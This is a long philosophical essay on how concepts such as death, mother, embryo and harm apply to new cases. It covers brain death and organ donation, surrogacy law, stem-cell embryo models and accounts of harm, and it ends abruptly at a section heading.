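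This answer leaves no gaps where usage eventually settles down, but it makes the truth of a remark depend on accidents. Imagine two islands that are alike until the first airplane arrives. On each, a woman once said, "All birds are alive," and died a year before it came. She was wrong on the island where the airplane first appears in the sky but right on the one where it comes down unseen and people find it on the ground, and only the pilot's route makes the difference. Jackman replies that critics who appeal to ordinary practice confuse how people actually report each other's words with what people believe about meaning in general. This reply is fair as far as it goes, because historians do report Newton's claims with today's word "mass".

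Physicists have changed how they use "mass" more than once. Newton thought that a body's mass is the same for all observers, which is wrong according to the textbooks in which mass grows with speed but right according to today's. Anyone who judges earlier claims by later usage has to say which later usage counts. They could choose the usage that best serves the concept's earlier functions, but then they would have to rank those functions.

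## Death after the mechanical ventilator

A physicist asked for a body's mass can ask which mass is meant, but a doctor can hardly ask which kind of death is meant when a family wants to know whether a patient is dead. For most of history, doctors didn't need to ask. The brain stem, the lowest part of the brain, drives breathing. Without breathing, the heart runs out of oxygen and stops, and without a heartbeat the brain dies within minutes. If any one of these failed, the others soon did too, so a doctor who found no pulse could declare death without deciding which loss mattered.

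A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe. The heart has its own pacemaker, so with enough oxygen it can keep beating after the whole brain has stopped working. The patient is warm and has a pulse but will never wake up or breathe unaided. This is a novel case for the concept *dead*, because in the paradigm cases breathing, heartbeat and brain function had all stopped. Machines can also keep the brain alive without a heartbeat. During some operations the surgeon stops the heart while a pump does its work, and nobody thinks that the patient has died.

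### What the Harvard committee proposed

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by Henry Beecher, proposed counting such patients as dead. Surgeons had just begun to transplant human hearts. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls that people wondered whether the donors were already dead or whether losing their hearts had killed them.

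In the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the members described four signs:

1. The patient does not respond to anything, even intense pain.
2. The patient makes no movement for an hour, and no effort to breathe when doctors turn off the ventilator for three minutes.
3. The patient has no reflexes, and the pupils stay wide in bright light.
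4. A recording of the brain's electrical activity is flat. This sign only confirms the others.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out sedative drugs and a body temperature below 90°F, either of which can mimic the condition.

The committee gave two practical reasons for a new definition of death. The first was that patients who had permanently lost their intellect bore a great burden and also placed one on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds. The second was that out-of-date criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. The members wanted doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise doctors would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive.

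They had reason to worry about the law. In 1957 a car accident killed Hugh Smith and left his wife Lucy in a coma until she died 17 days later. A petitioner argued that the couple had died at the same moment, because both had lost the power to will in the crash. The Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the petition and remarked that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead."

The committee argues only briefly that these patients really were dead: an organ that has permanently stopped functioning is dead for all practical purposes, and these patients' brains had permanently stopped. This implies that their brains were dead, but a patient whose kidneys have permanently stopped is not dead, so the argument needs a further premise about why the brain is different. Truog similarly says that equating irreversible coma with death isn't entirely intuitive. He also recalls that the committee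 mentioned a new definition of death only in the subtitle, but the committee presents irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death" in its first sentence.

The committee's reasons don't fit the schema, even though the committee may seem to have applied the functional criterion. The schema concerns the function that kept a concept in use, and nobody had kept the concept *dead* because it freed hospital beds or provided organs for transplant. The committee expected these benefits from a new way of applying the concept.

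### The jobs of "dead"

The concept of death has only recently been used to permit the removal of vital organs. It has older uses: once people accept that someone has died, doctors stop treatment, the family mourns and buries the body, and heirs receive the property. The table shows which criterion each use favors for a ventilated patient whose brain has ceased to function. She is already dead by the brain criterion, but by the circulatory criterion she will not be dead until her blood stops circulating.

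| Job of "dead" | What the job requires | Criterion it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Ending treatment | Treatment can no longer restore the patient | Brain |
| Permitting organ removal | Surgeons do not wrong the donor, and the organs still have a blood supply | Brain, if the patient is beyond being wronged |
| Starting mourning | The family can recognize the change and bury the body | Circulatory, for most families |
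| Passing on property | Everyone accepts one definite time of death | Either, if the law names it in advance |

The first row of the table matters less than it did in 1968. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1974 that a doctor should turn off the ventilator because nothing justifies prolonging the life of a body without a functioning brain. The patient's heart will then stop, so nobody has to redefine death. If doctors may stop futile treatment of living patients, organ removal is the only job in the table that still needs the brain criterion.

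Calling a ventilated patient dead would permit surgeons to use her organs, but that doesn't show that she is dead, because many other patients also have useful organs, including some who are conscious. The dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead, also protects donors. The function of "dead" is therefore better described as marking the people from whom surgeons can take vital organs without wronging them. To apply this description to the ventilated patient, we first have to know whether taking her heart would wrong her, and many people think that depends on whether she is still alive.

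### Death as the end of an organism

In 1981 the neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues offered an argument that doesn't depend on any of these jobs. It relies on a distinction, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* also draws, between what death is and how doctors can tell that it has occurred. Bernat, Culver and Gert (1981), in *On the definition and criterion of death*, defined death as the permanent cessation of functioning of the organism as a whole. Their criterion was the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

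1. An organism can die while some of its cells live on, so death is the end of the organism as a whole.
2. An organism functions as a whole only while something integrates its parts.
3. In human beings the brain does this.
4. Therefore a human being whose whole brain has irreversibly ceased to function is dead, even if a ventilator keeps other organs working.

They added that the loss of brain function had always been the implicit criterion. On this view, a stopped heart was a reliable sign of death because the brain soon stopped too. Death is then rather like gold in Kripke and Putnam's account, in that it has a nature people could be wrong about. The Harvard committee's interest in hospital beds is irrelevant to what death is. If Lucy Smith's whole brain stopped working in the crash, the Arkansas judges were mistaken about when she died.

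The neurologist Alan Shewmon disputed the third step. *Controversies in the Determination of Death*, a 2008 report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, describes his evidence at length. In a 1998 survey, Shewmon collected more than a hundred documented cases in which the heart of a patient diagnosed as brain-dead kept beating for over a week. In one case the heart had by then been beating for more than 14 years, and it stopped in 2004, over 20 years after the diagnosis. How long the heart kept beating depended on the patient's age, the cause of the injury and the condition of the rest of the body. Shewmon concluded that the condition of the rest of the body mattered more than that of the brain.

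In 2001 he listed functions that continue in at least some of these bodies without the brain. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections, develop fevers and balance the chemicals in their blood. Brain-dead children have grown in proportion and reached sexual maturity, and brain-dead women have successfully carried pregnancies. A ventilator only moves air, so it can't coordinate these functions.

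One criticism of brain death that Lizza (2015) lists is that total brain failure has the same effects on the rest of the body as a cut through the top of the spinal cord, which disconnects the body from the brain. But someone with such an injury may be fully conscious. If a body without the brain's control were no longer an organism, we would have to say that a conscious person's organism had died.

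Bernat and another neurologist, Eelco Wijdicks, replied that Shewmon's cases were "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Others suspected that doctors had misdiagnosed many of the patients. The first reply does little to support the third step. A single body that stayed integrated for years without a working brain would show that integration does not require one, however many others failed within days. Doctors also usually withdraw treatment soon after the diagnosis, so it is hard to know how rare such cases would otherwise be.

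Bernat later contributed to *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 47 articles on 1,610 patients whose bodies doctors had continued to support. The body eventually failed in an estimated 99.9 percent of cases, after 8 days on average, though the times ranged from 1.6 hours to 19.5 years. It reports nine misdiagnoses. In eight of these, some finding conflicted with the guidelines, but the patient's prognosis was no better. The ninth was a newborn who recovered fully. None of the patients whose bodies survived for at least a week recovered.

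This is good evidence that a careful diagnosis predicts the outcome, which matters greatly to a family deciding what to do. It is weaker evidence that the patients were already dead, because a living patient could also have a condition that is almost always fatal within days.

Shewmon disputes even the prognosis in one famous case. Doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead, but she survived for more than four years after officials issued her death certificate. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports that Shewmon examined her, reviewed many videos and concluded that she had become minimally conscious before her heart stopped in 2018. His opinion conflicts with the finding that nobody recovered after a week. If he is right, the tests can fail to show that a loss is irreversible. The definition of death would be unaffected, because Bernat and his colleagues could say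 that she had not died when doctors thought she had.

### Breathing as the work of an organism

The President's Council set out two positions in its report. The first is that Shewmon's evidence leaves enough doubt that doctors should treat patients with total brain failure as living, though they may still stop futile treatment. The second is that these patients are dead, but for a different reason from the one Bernat and his colleagues gave. Its defenders accepted that the patients' bodies may remain integrated.

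*Controversies in the Determination of Death*, a 2008 white paper by the President's Council on Bioethics, argued that an organism must sustain itself by interacting with its surroundings. This "fundamental vital work" requires three capacities: being open to the world, acting on it to get what the organism needs, and feeling a need that drives it to act. A person who breathes unaided draws in air in response to a need for oxygen. A ventilated patient with total brain failure does not, because the machine moves the air whether or not anything in her drives her to breathe.

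This account classifies the difficult cases more plausibly than integration does. A person with a severed spinal cord may need a ventilator but is conscious, and therefore alive. A patient in a vegetative state, who shows no sign of self-awareness but wakes, sleeps and breathes unaided, is also alive. Only someone who has irreversibly lost both consciousness and the drive to breathe is dead.

It is hard to explain why breathing counts and fighting an infection doesn't, because the immune system also detects something from outside and acts to preserve the body. The Council answered that breathing expresses a drive of the whole organism, but it also said that the patient need not consciously feel this drive. Without any feeling, the drive seems to be a brain stem mechanism that responds to carbon dioxide, and it is hard to see why that mechanism belongs to the whole organism more than the immune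 system does. An early embryo is a counterexample to any wider version of the account, because it is a living organism but neither breathes nor is conscious. The Council limited its account to higher animals and left other organisms for later.

The British neurologist Christopher Pallis had already singled out consciousness and breathing, on the grounds that they correspond to the conscious soul and the breath of life in the Judeo-Christian tradition. His argument influenced doctors in the United Kingdom, where they can declare death once brain-stem function is permanently lost. The Council wanted a reason that would hold in every culture. It also rejected the British test as too risky, because it held that doctors can be sure the loss is irreversible only once the whole brain has failed.

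The defenders of the second position thus kept the old verdict after giving up the old reason for it. This should make readers cautious, as they should be when someone adds a clause to the function of *signature* to save a familiar example. It doesn't show that the new reason is bad, since people are often right about something before they can explain why.

### Two deaths, or one death and a new rule

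Since brain and circulation can now fail years apart, some philosophers would split the concept of death in two. John Lizza thinks that a person cannot survive the loss of every mental capacity. He says the living organism that remains on the ventilator is of a kind that only medical technology makes possible. On a two-death view, the person dies when the capacity for consciousness is gone, and the organism dies later. Each of the two concepts could then serve some of the functions in the table, so that surgeons could remove organs after the first death and families could bury the body after the second.

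The Council objected that human beings die as animals do, and that a vegetative patient would count as dead although nobody would bury a breathing body. A defender of two deaths can agree about burial, because it would follow the second death. The Council's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that short of total brain failure, doctors have no reliable way to know that a patient has permanently lost the capacity for thought and feeling. A surgeon who acted on the first death might therefore take the heart of someone who could still feel.

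Truog is among those who would change the donation rule instead. The Council's report describes how legislators could do this. They would first make the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing the only legal standard for death. Then they would amend the organ donation laws, which let surgeons take organs "upon or after death", to also allow it once the patient's whole brain had irreversibly ceased to function. The same patients could donate as before, but the law would treat them as living until surgeons took their organs. The United Nations drafters similarly left the concept of a signature alone and changed which messages had legal effect.

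Truog's proposal frees doctors from defending a doubtful claim about biology. Its critics reply that surgeons would be killing patients, and that people who learned this might refuse to donate. They also ask why, if surgeons may take a living patient's heart, brain failure should be the limit. Truog and his allies answer that the donor has consented and, having permanently lost consciousness, has nothing left to lose. This seems a good answer for total brain failure, but a vegetative patient who had consented might meet the same conditions, and that patient might have hidden consciousness, as the Council worried. The critics' prediction about donation is plausible, but people may also lose trust if they come to think that doctors call donors dead only to use their organs.

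Some states give patients or families a say in which standard applies. According to Lizza, New Jersey law lets people who reject brain death have doctors apply only the traditional criterion of circulation and breathing, while New York allows but doesn't require doctors to accommodate a family's views. McMath's family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive although she had a death certificate in California. If death is a biological fact, moving her to another state could not have changed whether she was dead. New Jersey's law is consistent with this, since a state can treat someone as alive out of respect for her beliefs.

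### The law and the bedside tests

The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 is still the model for state laws in the United States. Under it, a person is dead after irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". LifeSiteNews' *The committee in charge of the legal definition of 'brain death'*, which opposes any loosening of the standard, reprints the act and a proposed revision. The revision changed "irreversible" to "permanent" and required coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brain-stem reflexes instead of the loss of all brain functions. It also let people object to the use of neurological criteria to determine death. In June 2023 the drafters were deadlocked over whether to revise the act at all.

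One argument for revising the standard for brain death is that bedside tests cannot check every function of the brain. In some patients who meet the criteria, for example, part of the brain still helps regulate the body's water through hormones. LifeSiteNews' *New Kentucky law protects vulnerable people from organ harvesting* objected in 2026 that Kentucky's statute requires the loss of all brain function, while the American Academy of Neurology's guideline lets doctors declare death when parts of the brain still work. If so, the statute and the guideline conflict, but that could be a reason to change either one. The article's other objection, that the guideline lets doctors declare death in patients whose limbs move, is weaker. The spinal cord can move a limb without the brain, and the Harvard committee had already noticed that the spinal cord fails less regularly than the brain.

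Kentucky passed a law in 2026 that requires surgical teams to pause if a donor shows signs of life. Legislators acted because of T.J. Hoover, who woke up while a team was preparing to take his organs. His relatives had heard that he was brain-dead, but LEX 18's *What Kentucky's new organ donation law means for patients and families* reports his sister saying that nobody had recorded this diagnosis in his chart. The case is a strong argument for safeguards, but it doesn't show that a patient who met the neurological criterion woke up.

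### Restarting the circulation of a dead donor

The circulatory criterion may not avoid these difficulties. In about half of US donations, doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death a few minutes later. NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026) describes new rules for such donations, in force from November 18, 2026. They let donation teams talk to a family before it has decided to end treatment, and they make it easier to pause an organ recovery. Critics fear that families will feel pressure to give up. The Harvard committee had similar concerns in 1968, when it wanted doctors with no part in a transplant to declare death.

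A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), raises a question about the criterion. After declaring death, surgeons block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to send blood through the other organs, which keeps them healthy. The heart may start beating again. Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) reports that the American College of Physicians objected in 2021 that the loss of circulation was apparently not irreversible if surgeons could reverse it. The donor becomes brain-dead, but only because the surgeons kept blood from the brain.

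Defenders reply that the test is whether circulation to the *brain* ever returns. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees transplants, referred the organization that runs the transplant system to several papers on this "permanence principle". A loss is permanent if nobody will reverse it, even if somebody could, whereas it is irreversible only if nobody could. Doctors might be able to restart some donors' hearts a few minutes after they stop, but choose not to try. Circulatory donation without NRP therefore seems to depend on permanence too. NRP, however, restores circulation in the body, so the loss is not even permanent unless "circulation" means circulation to the brain.

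With that restriction, the circulatory criterion is a way of ensuring the loss of brain function, much as Bernat and his colleagues had said of the stopped heart. The dispute over NRP therefore depends partly on the older dispute about the brain. The restriction is reasonable if Bernat and his colleagues were right. But if Shewmon is right that a body can remain a living organism without a brain, NRP may restore the functions whose loss was the donor's death.

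It also depends on whether surgeons can keep blood from the brain. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, said in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that teams had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain. On November 6, 2026, the board of the US transplant network approved its first national policy on NRP, effective December 6. Surgeons are to cut the arteries as well as clamp them, so that any blood that leaks past a clamp drains away. The policy also recommends against drugs that would paralyze the donor and hide any movement. Critics say most surgeons already clamp and cut, and Morgan doubts that the policy protects donors much more than before. Raymond Lynch of HRSA said the procedure is safe if surgeons perform it properly.

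The board's president, John Magee, had asked for similar precautions in OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* that May. He named a returning drive to breathe as one sign that blood had reached the brain, and wanted any donor who showed signs of life to go straight back to the doctors who had been treating them. The advice is sensible, but it means that declaring death a few minutes after the heart stops is partly a prediction about what the surgeons will do next.

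### If nobody needed organs

Brain death could be real death even if doctors had an ulterior motive for introducing the concept. Critics sometimes argue that it is a fiction because doctors invented it to get organs, though De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death*, suspects that some of the controversy comes from misreading the history. A chemist who wants to sell a metal as gold may still be right that it is gold, and we find out by testing the metal. Similarly, whether Bernat's argument is sound depends on whether organisms need a working brain. If the critics are right about the motive, that is a reason to check the argument carefully, as Shewmon did.

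If laboratories could grow every organ anyone needs, surgeons would no longer need donors. If ventilated patients without brain function were dead only because classifying them as dead supplied organs, they would then stop being dead. Bernat and the Council would both say that the laboratories make no difference to who is dead, and this is surely what most people believe. If the biological account fails, the practical benefits can't rescue it either, because a patient whose organism is still alive doesn't die just because other people need her organs.

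Practical reasons could matter more if biology leaves the question open. In *Defining Death*, Lizza notes that Bernat assumes, among other things, that every organism is either alive or dead and that death is an event, not a process. If dying is gradual, there may be a period when no biological fact settles whether the ventilated patient is alive. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who directed an earlier presidential commission on the subject, wrote that a society's choice of a definition need not be arbitrary if it has good reasons. Legislators could then draw the line early enough to permit organ donation, but not so early that a conscious patient on a ventilator would count as dead, because she is alive on every account, however useful her organs might be.

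## Parents and embryos after assisted reproduction

Doctors and judges may disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator is dead because they disagree about what makes a body a living organism. But a court may not know who a newborn's mother is even when it has no biological questions left to answer.

Until the 1980s, the woman who gave birth to a child had always supplied the egg, and she usually raised the child too, though some children were adopted. In vitro fertilization changed this by letting doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilize them in a dish and place an embryo in her uterus or another woman's. In egg donation, a woman carries and raises a child who grew from another woman's egg. In gestational surrogacy, a woman carries a child for someone else to raise, often the woman who supplied the egg. If a couple use both a donor and a surrogate, the child's genetic, gestational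 and rearing mothers are three different women.

### The jobs of "mother"

People have long used the identity of a child's mother to determine who must look after the child, whose consent they need and who the child is descended from. With assisted reproduction, these can be different women.

| Job of "mother" | Woman it picks out |
|---|---|
| Showing who is responsible for the child from birth | The gestational mother, if someone has to be responsible at once; the rearing mother, if the responsibility has to last |
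| Showing whose consent counts during pregnancy | The gestational mother |
| Showing whose consent counts after birth, for example to an operation | Whoever is responsible for the child |
| Showing from whom the child descends | The genetic mother |

People can do some of these jobs without the word "mother". A doctor who suspects an inherited disease needs the medical history of the woman who supplied the egg, and one who suspects harm from a drug taken in pregnancy needs to ask the woman who gave birth. Neither doctor has to know which woman is legally the mother. But a hospital has to hand the baby to somebody, so the hardest question to leave undecided is who is responsible for the child.

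### How a California court chose by intention

Crispina Calvert had had her uterus removed, but her ovaries still produced eggs. In January 1990 Anna Johnson agreed to carry an embryo made from Crispina's egg and her husband Mark's sperm, and to give up all parental rights, in return for $10,000 and a life insurance policy. Johnson and the Calverts fell out during the pregnancy, and she wrote that she would keep the child unless they paid the rest of the money. Both sides sued, and the boy was born that September. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described the case as the first in the nation to decide between a woman who provides the egg and one who gives birth.

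In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to apply a 1975 statute to a surrogacy dispute. Legislators had passed the statute to abolish the legal difference between legitimate and illegitimate children, when disputes about surrogacy were virtually unknown. It allowed a woman to prove that she was a child's "natural mother" by showing that she had given birth. The court held that she could also prove it by a blood test, as a man could prove that he was the father. Johnson had given birth to the child, and Calvert had the blood test. The statute's purpose is unusually well documented, but it does not help decide between the two women, because equal treatment for all children is compatible with any rule about who their mothers are.

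An old legal maxim holds that gestation demonstrates who the mother is, but it did not help either, because it is ambiguous. It may mean that giving birth makes a woman the mother, or only that giving birth is excellent evidence that the child is genetically hers. Similarly, a stopped heart may be death itself or only a sign of it.

The majority held that when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child she would raise, in this case Calvert. Under the same rule, the natural mother in egg donation is the woman who gives birth. The rule does not clearly cover a couple who use both an egg donor and a surrogate, because the woman who plans to raise the child neither supplied the egg nor gave birth.

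The Supreme Court of California defended this rule partly on the grounds that the child would not have existed without the Calverts' plan, and that intentions people have deliberately bargained over should normally count. Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, objected that the child would not have existed without Johnson either, and that courts cannot order the delivery of a child as they might nuts and bolts. Both objections seem right. The majority had better reasons, which concerned what identifying a mother does for children. People who choose to bring a child into being are likely to want what is good for it. And if the intended parents changed their minds, a rule based on birth would leave the child with a surrogate who had never planned to raise it.

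Kennard would have asked which woman's care would be best for this particular child. The majority objected that this confuses parenthood with custody and leaves the child's position uncertain while the courts decide. The objection fits the ordinary use of "mother", since a woman who loses custody of her son is still his mother. It also fits a restriction that the functional criterion needs anyway, that a concept's function is what the general practice of applying it does, not the good that comes of applying it in a single case. Kennard was right that a general rule will sometimes favor an unfit couple, but the state can protect a child from them while still recognizing them as his parents.

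The American Civil Liberties Union had suggested that the boy had two mothers. The majority replied that California law recognizes only one, and that giving Johnson parental rights would diminish Calvert's role. This may be a good reason to leave one family undisturbed, but it does not show that the concept of a mother limits each child to one, since two women could share responsibility for a child, as two parents usually do.

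### Choosing by birth

Kennard described a model law, which California had not adopted, that makes the woman who gives birth the mother unless a court approved the surrogacy agreement before conception. In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 makes the woman who carried a child its mother, whoever supplied the egg, and the intended parents have to ask a court to transfer parenthood to them. Without a court order, Johnson would have been the mother under either rule.

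A midwife can apply such a rule without reading a contract or waiting for a blood test, because exactly one woman has given birth to the child and she is present. The British rule also lets the woman wait to decide whether to give the child up until after the birth, when she knows better what she is consenting to. But until a court acts, the law gives responsibility to a woman who may not want it and withholds it from a couple who do.

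California's rule gives priority to lasting care, while the British rule gives priority to immediate responsibility and the surrogate's consent. Neither rule treats genetic descent as decisive, since under both a woman who bears and raises a child from a donated egg is its mother. Lawmakers could agree on every biological fact and on all the functions of parenthood, and still choose different rules because they rank those functions differently.

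### Embryos that did not come from fertilization

A scientist can create a cloned embryo without sperm by replacing an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of a body cell, a technique called cell nuclear replacement. British law did not clearly cover such embryos, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". The ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, argued that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the act and that the regulator had no power over them. A High Court judge agreed, but the group lost on appeal and then in the House of Lords, at that time the country's highest court.

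E-Law Resources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* quotes Lord Bingham's view that the court's task was to give effect to Parliament's purpose. The judges read the words about fertilization as setting when the act begins to protect an embryo, not how the embryo must be created. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, they held that even if Parliament had known of cloning, it could not have meant to distinguish between embryos by how they were created.

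The trust also published a hostile comment. *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objects that some forms of mammalian cloning were well known in 1990 and that an official report had mentioned embryos created without fertilization in 1984. If so, the case was not new to the people who drafted the act, and they may have left cloned embryos out on purpose. The objection weakens the claim that Parliament was ignorant more than it weakens the ruling, because legislators who wanted scientists to obtain a license for research on embryos had little reason to let them clone embryos without one.

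Nobody in the case doubted that a cloned embryo was an embryo in the everyday sense, but people do doubt this of embryo models. Scientists make these models without an egg or sperm, from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes several types. A blastoid imitates the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the uterus. It has counterparts of the blastocyst's three founding tissues: the epiblast, which forms the body; the hypoblast, which helps form the yolk sac; and the trophoblast, which helps form the placenta. Other models skip this stage and imitate later ones.

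Some human blastoids have developed in an organized way for up to 21 days in culture, and other types of mouse embryo models have formed the beginnings of a nervous system and a heart. But blastoids made from mouse, cow, pig and monkey cells have developed very little further after being transferred to a uterus. Clark and colleagues conclude that no existing model is biologically equivalent to an embryo.

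### Defining an embryo by what it could become

If an embryo has to come from fertilization, cloned embryos are not embryos. If it only has to look like one, some blastoids may be. Rivron, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2023), in *An ethical framework for human embryology with embryo models*, proposed a legal definition that depends on neither origin nor appearance. Something is a human embryo, on their account, if:

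1. it is a group of human cells;
2. other elements support these cells by doing the work of the uterus and of tissues such as the placenta;
3. the cells and these elements together have the potential to form a fetus.

The definition excludes every model made from stem cells so far, as the Progress Educational Trust pointed out in *New legal definition of embryo proposed*. The definition could include a cloned embryo.

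Rivron and colleagues also suggested "tipping points" at which models should receive protection similar to that of embryos. The most direct test would be to put a human model into a uterus, but most people want to prevent that, so the group considered a test on animals. If models made from pig or monkey cells grew into live, fertile animals, this would be evidence that human models could develop too. The legal scholar Hank Greely takes a similar view, telling Quanta Magazine (2023) that human models will deserve the same protection as embryos if they ever seem capable of producing babies.

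Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, object that implantation, the placenta and early development differ between species, so success with pigs may not show what human cells can do. They add that no experiment can settle how far research should go, because that requires ethical reasons. Both points are good but, as Lewis and Holm accept, they count against treating animal tests as decisive, not against using them.

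The supporting elements raise a further difficulty for the definition. If they must actually be present, an embryo in a clinic's freezer is not an embryo, because no uterus supports it. If the cells only need to be *able* to form a fetus with suitable support, the definition must limit how much support is allowed. Otherwise, a very incomplete model might qualify, given a machine advanced enough to supply whatever is missing. One possible limit is to require that the structure organize its own development. Denker (2021), in *Autonomy in the Development of Stem Cell-Derived Embryoids*, emphasizes this kind of autonomy, along with whether the structure forms a whole organism.

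Many embryos from ordinary fertilization could never form a fetus, for instance because they have the wrong number of chromosomes. Taken literally, the definition implies that these are not embryos, but a fertility doctor would call them defective embryos. Cummins's account of function had the same problem with a heart that cannot pump. A defender can reply that an embryo need only belong to a *kind* that normally has the potential. This reply counts defective embryos as embryos, but applying it to a new model requires knowing which kind the model belongs to, which was the original question.

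### What regulators have done instead

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines for scientists, which do not override national law. In 2021 it distinguished "integrated" embryo models, which include the tissues that support an embryo, from "non-integrated" ones, and required stricter review of the former. *Complexity without ethics*, a comment from the Progress Educational Trust, defends the idea behind this distinction, that integrated models had greater potential to develop. However, Clark and colleagues found that some models without a trophoblast, one of the supporting tissues, also develop in an organized way, so the presence of these tissues was a poor guide to potential.

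ISSCR (2025) dropped the distinction. A specialized committee should now review all research with three-dimensional human models, and the research needs a clear scientific rationale and a defined endpoint. Nobody may transfer a human model to the uterus of a woman or an animal, or grow one outside the body to the point where it might survive.

These rules do not require anyone to decide whether a model is an embryo. Clark and colleagues say that models are not embryos, but want them reviewed more like embryos if they come to resemble them more closely. Lewis and Holm welcome the new rules but complain that they give no reason why cultures must have a time limit. They also worry that, because committees review one protocol at a time, a laboratory could build a model in several steps and attract close scrutiny only at the last. They propose that scientists consult the committee whenever a step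 is meant to make the structure more like a whole embryo.

The ISSCR's *Glossary* defines embryo models as structures "designed to model" features of human embryos, so the definition depends on their makers' purpose. But a structure that scientists designed only for study might still be able to form a fetus. It would then be a model by the ISSCR's definition and an embryo by that of Rivron and colleagues.

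Clark and colleagues described national oversight in 2025 as complex and in flux. Britain had a code of practice, but its working group was still trying to raise money to implement it, according to the trust's *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*. Australia treats blastocyst-like structures as embryos, according to *ISSCR Issues Updated Guidelines to Regulate Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models* on the news site Particle.news.

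### The function of the concept and the capacity of the cells

The California judges extended *mother* by the function of the concept. They already knew whose egg it was and who had given birth, and no further test could have shown that Crispina Calvert was the boy's mother. They had to decide what people need to know when they ask who a child's mother is. Rivron and colleagues extended *embryo* by what the thing can do, as someone might count a shard of glass as a knife because it cuts. Under their definition, a laboratory could discover that a model is an embryo.

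The House of Lords, however, had extended *embryo* to cover cloned embryos based on the term's function in the 1990 act, which was to bring certain research under control. The judges did not need to know whether a cloned embryo could become a fetus.

Even a definition based on a capacity needs a reason for choosing that capacity. A blastoid may be able to attach to cells from the lining of the uterus without being able to form a fetus. A scientist who studies why pregnancies fail in the first days may care most about attachment, and she can reasonably group the blastoid with embryos. Greely chooses the capacity to produce a baby because he wants to know which cells the law should protect.

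## What the jobs of "harm" and "human" settle in new cases

Greely chose his test for embryos for a moral purpose, and people often use the concepts *harm* and *human* for moral purposes too. Doctors promise to do no harm, and treaties list human rights. If a concept's job is moral, we may have to answer the moral question a new case raises before we can tell whether the concept applies.

### Accounts of harm

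Many philosophers favor the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. A man who slips on an icy step and breaks his leg would have been better off if he had not slipped, so the fall harmed him.

The account has trouble with preemption, where one bad event prevents a worse one. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, imagine that the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off if both eyes had been sprayed, so the account implies that spraying one did not harm him. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, gives an example of the opposite mistake. Someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have offered to take her out for a meal, which would have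 pleased her even more. The account implies that the kind words harmed her.

Immerman proposes comparing what a person did with doing nothing, which gives the right answer in both cases. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this fails when somebody does several things at once. For example, a surgeon who insults a patient while saving his life leaves him better off than if she had done nothing, but the insult may still harm him.

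Adam Wingårdh thinks counterfactual accounts fail in ordinary cases too. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), he argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he wouldn't have been. If the man had not slipped, he might have got safely to work or walked in front of a bus, and there may be no fact about which would have happened.

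Non-comparative accounts consider only the victim's state. For Seana Shiffrin, a harm is a state that clashes with a person's will or is deeply alien to it. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that mice probably have no will, yet people can certainly harm them. A clash with someone's will is also not enough for harm, because a mother who orders her child to stop playing in the mud does not harm the child.

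A broader account counts any bad state as a harm. A state is bad if it falls below an acceptable level of health, friendship or some other part of well-being. But a brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence harms her, although average intelligence is not a bad state. Rabenberg also imagines a magician who replaces a torn-off arm with one that aches and often goes numb. The patient is now in a bad state that the magician caused, but the magician has not harmed him.

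Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that moral theorists should stop using the notion of harm. He required an account of harm to classify the clear cases correctly, apply to different sorts of beings, and explain what all harms have in common, without assuming a theory of well-being or assuming that harming is wrong. The account should also make harm something worth caring about in planning one's own life and something moral rules could forbid. He found that every existing account failed. He also suspected that people are more inclined to call an act harmful when they think it wrong.

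Johansson and Risberg answer that Bradley overlooked a simple analysis, on which an event harms someone if it adversely affects her well-being. They do not define "adversely affects", but they point out that people already understand it from other contexts, as when a crash adversely affects an economy. The analysis may well be true, but it is not much help with novel cases, because anyone unsure whether an event harms someone will usually be just as unsure whether it adversely affects her. Johansson and Risberg count this shared uncertainty as a virtue, which it is for an analysis of the existing concept.

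### What people use "harm" for

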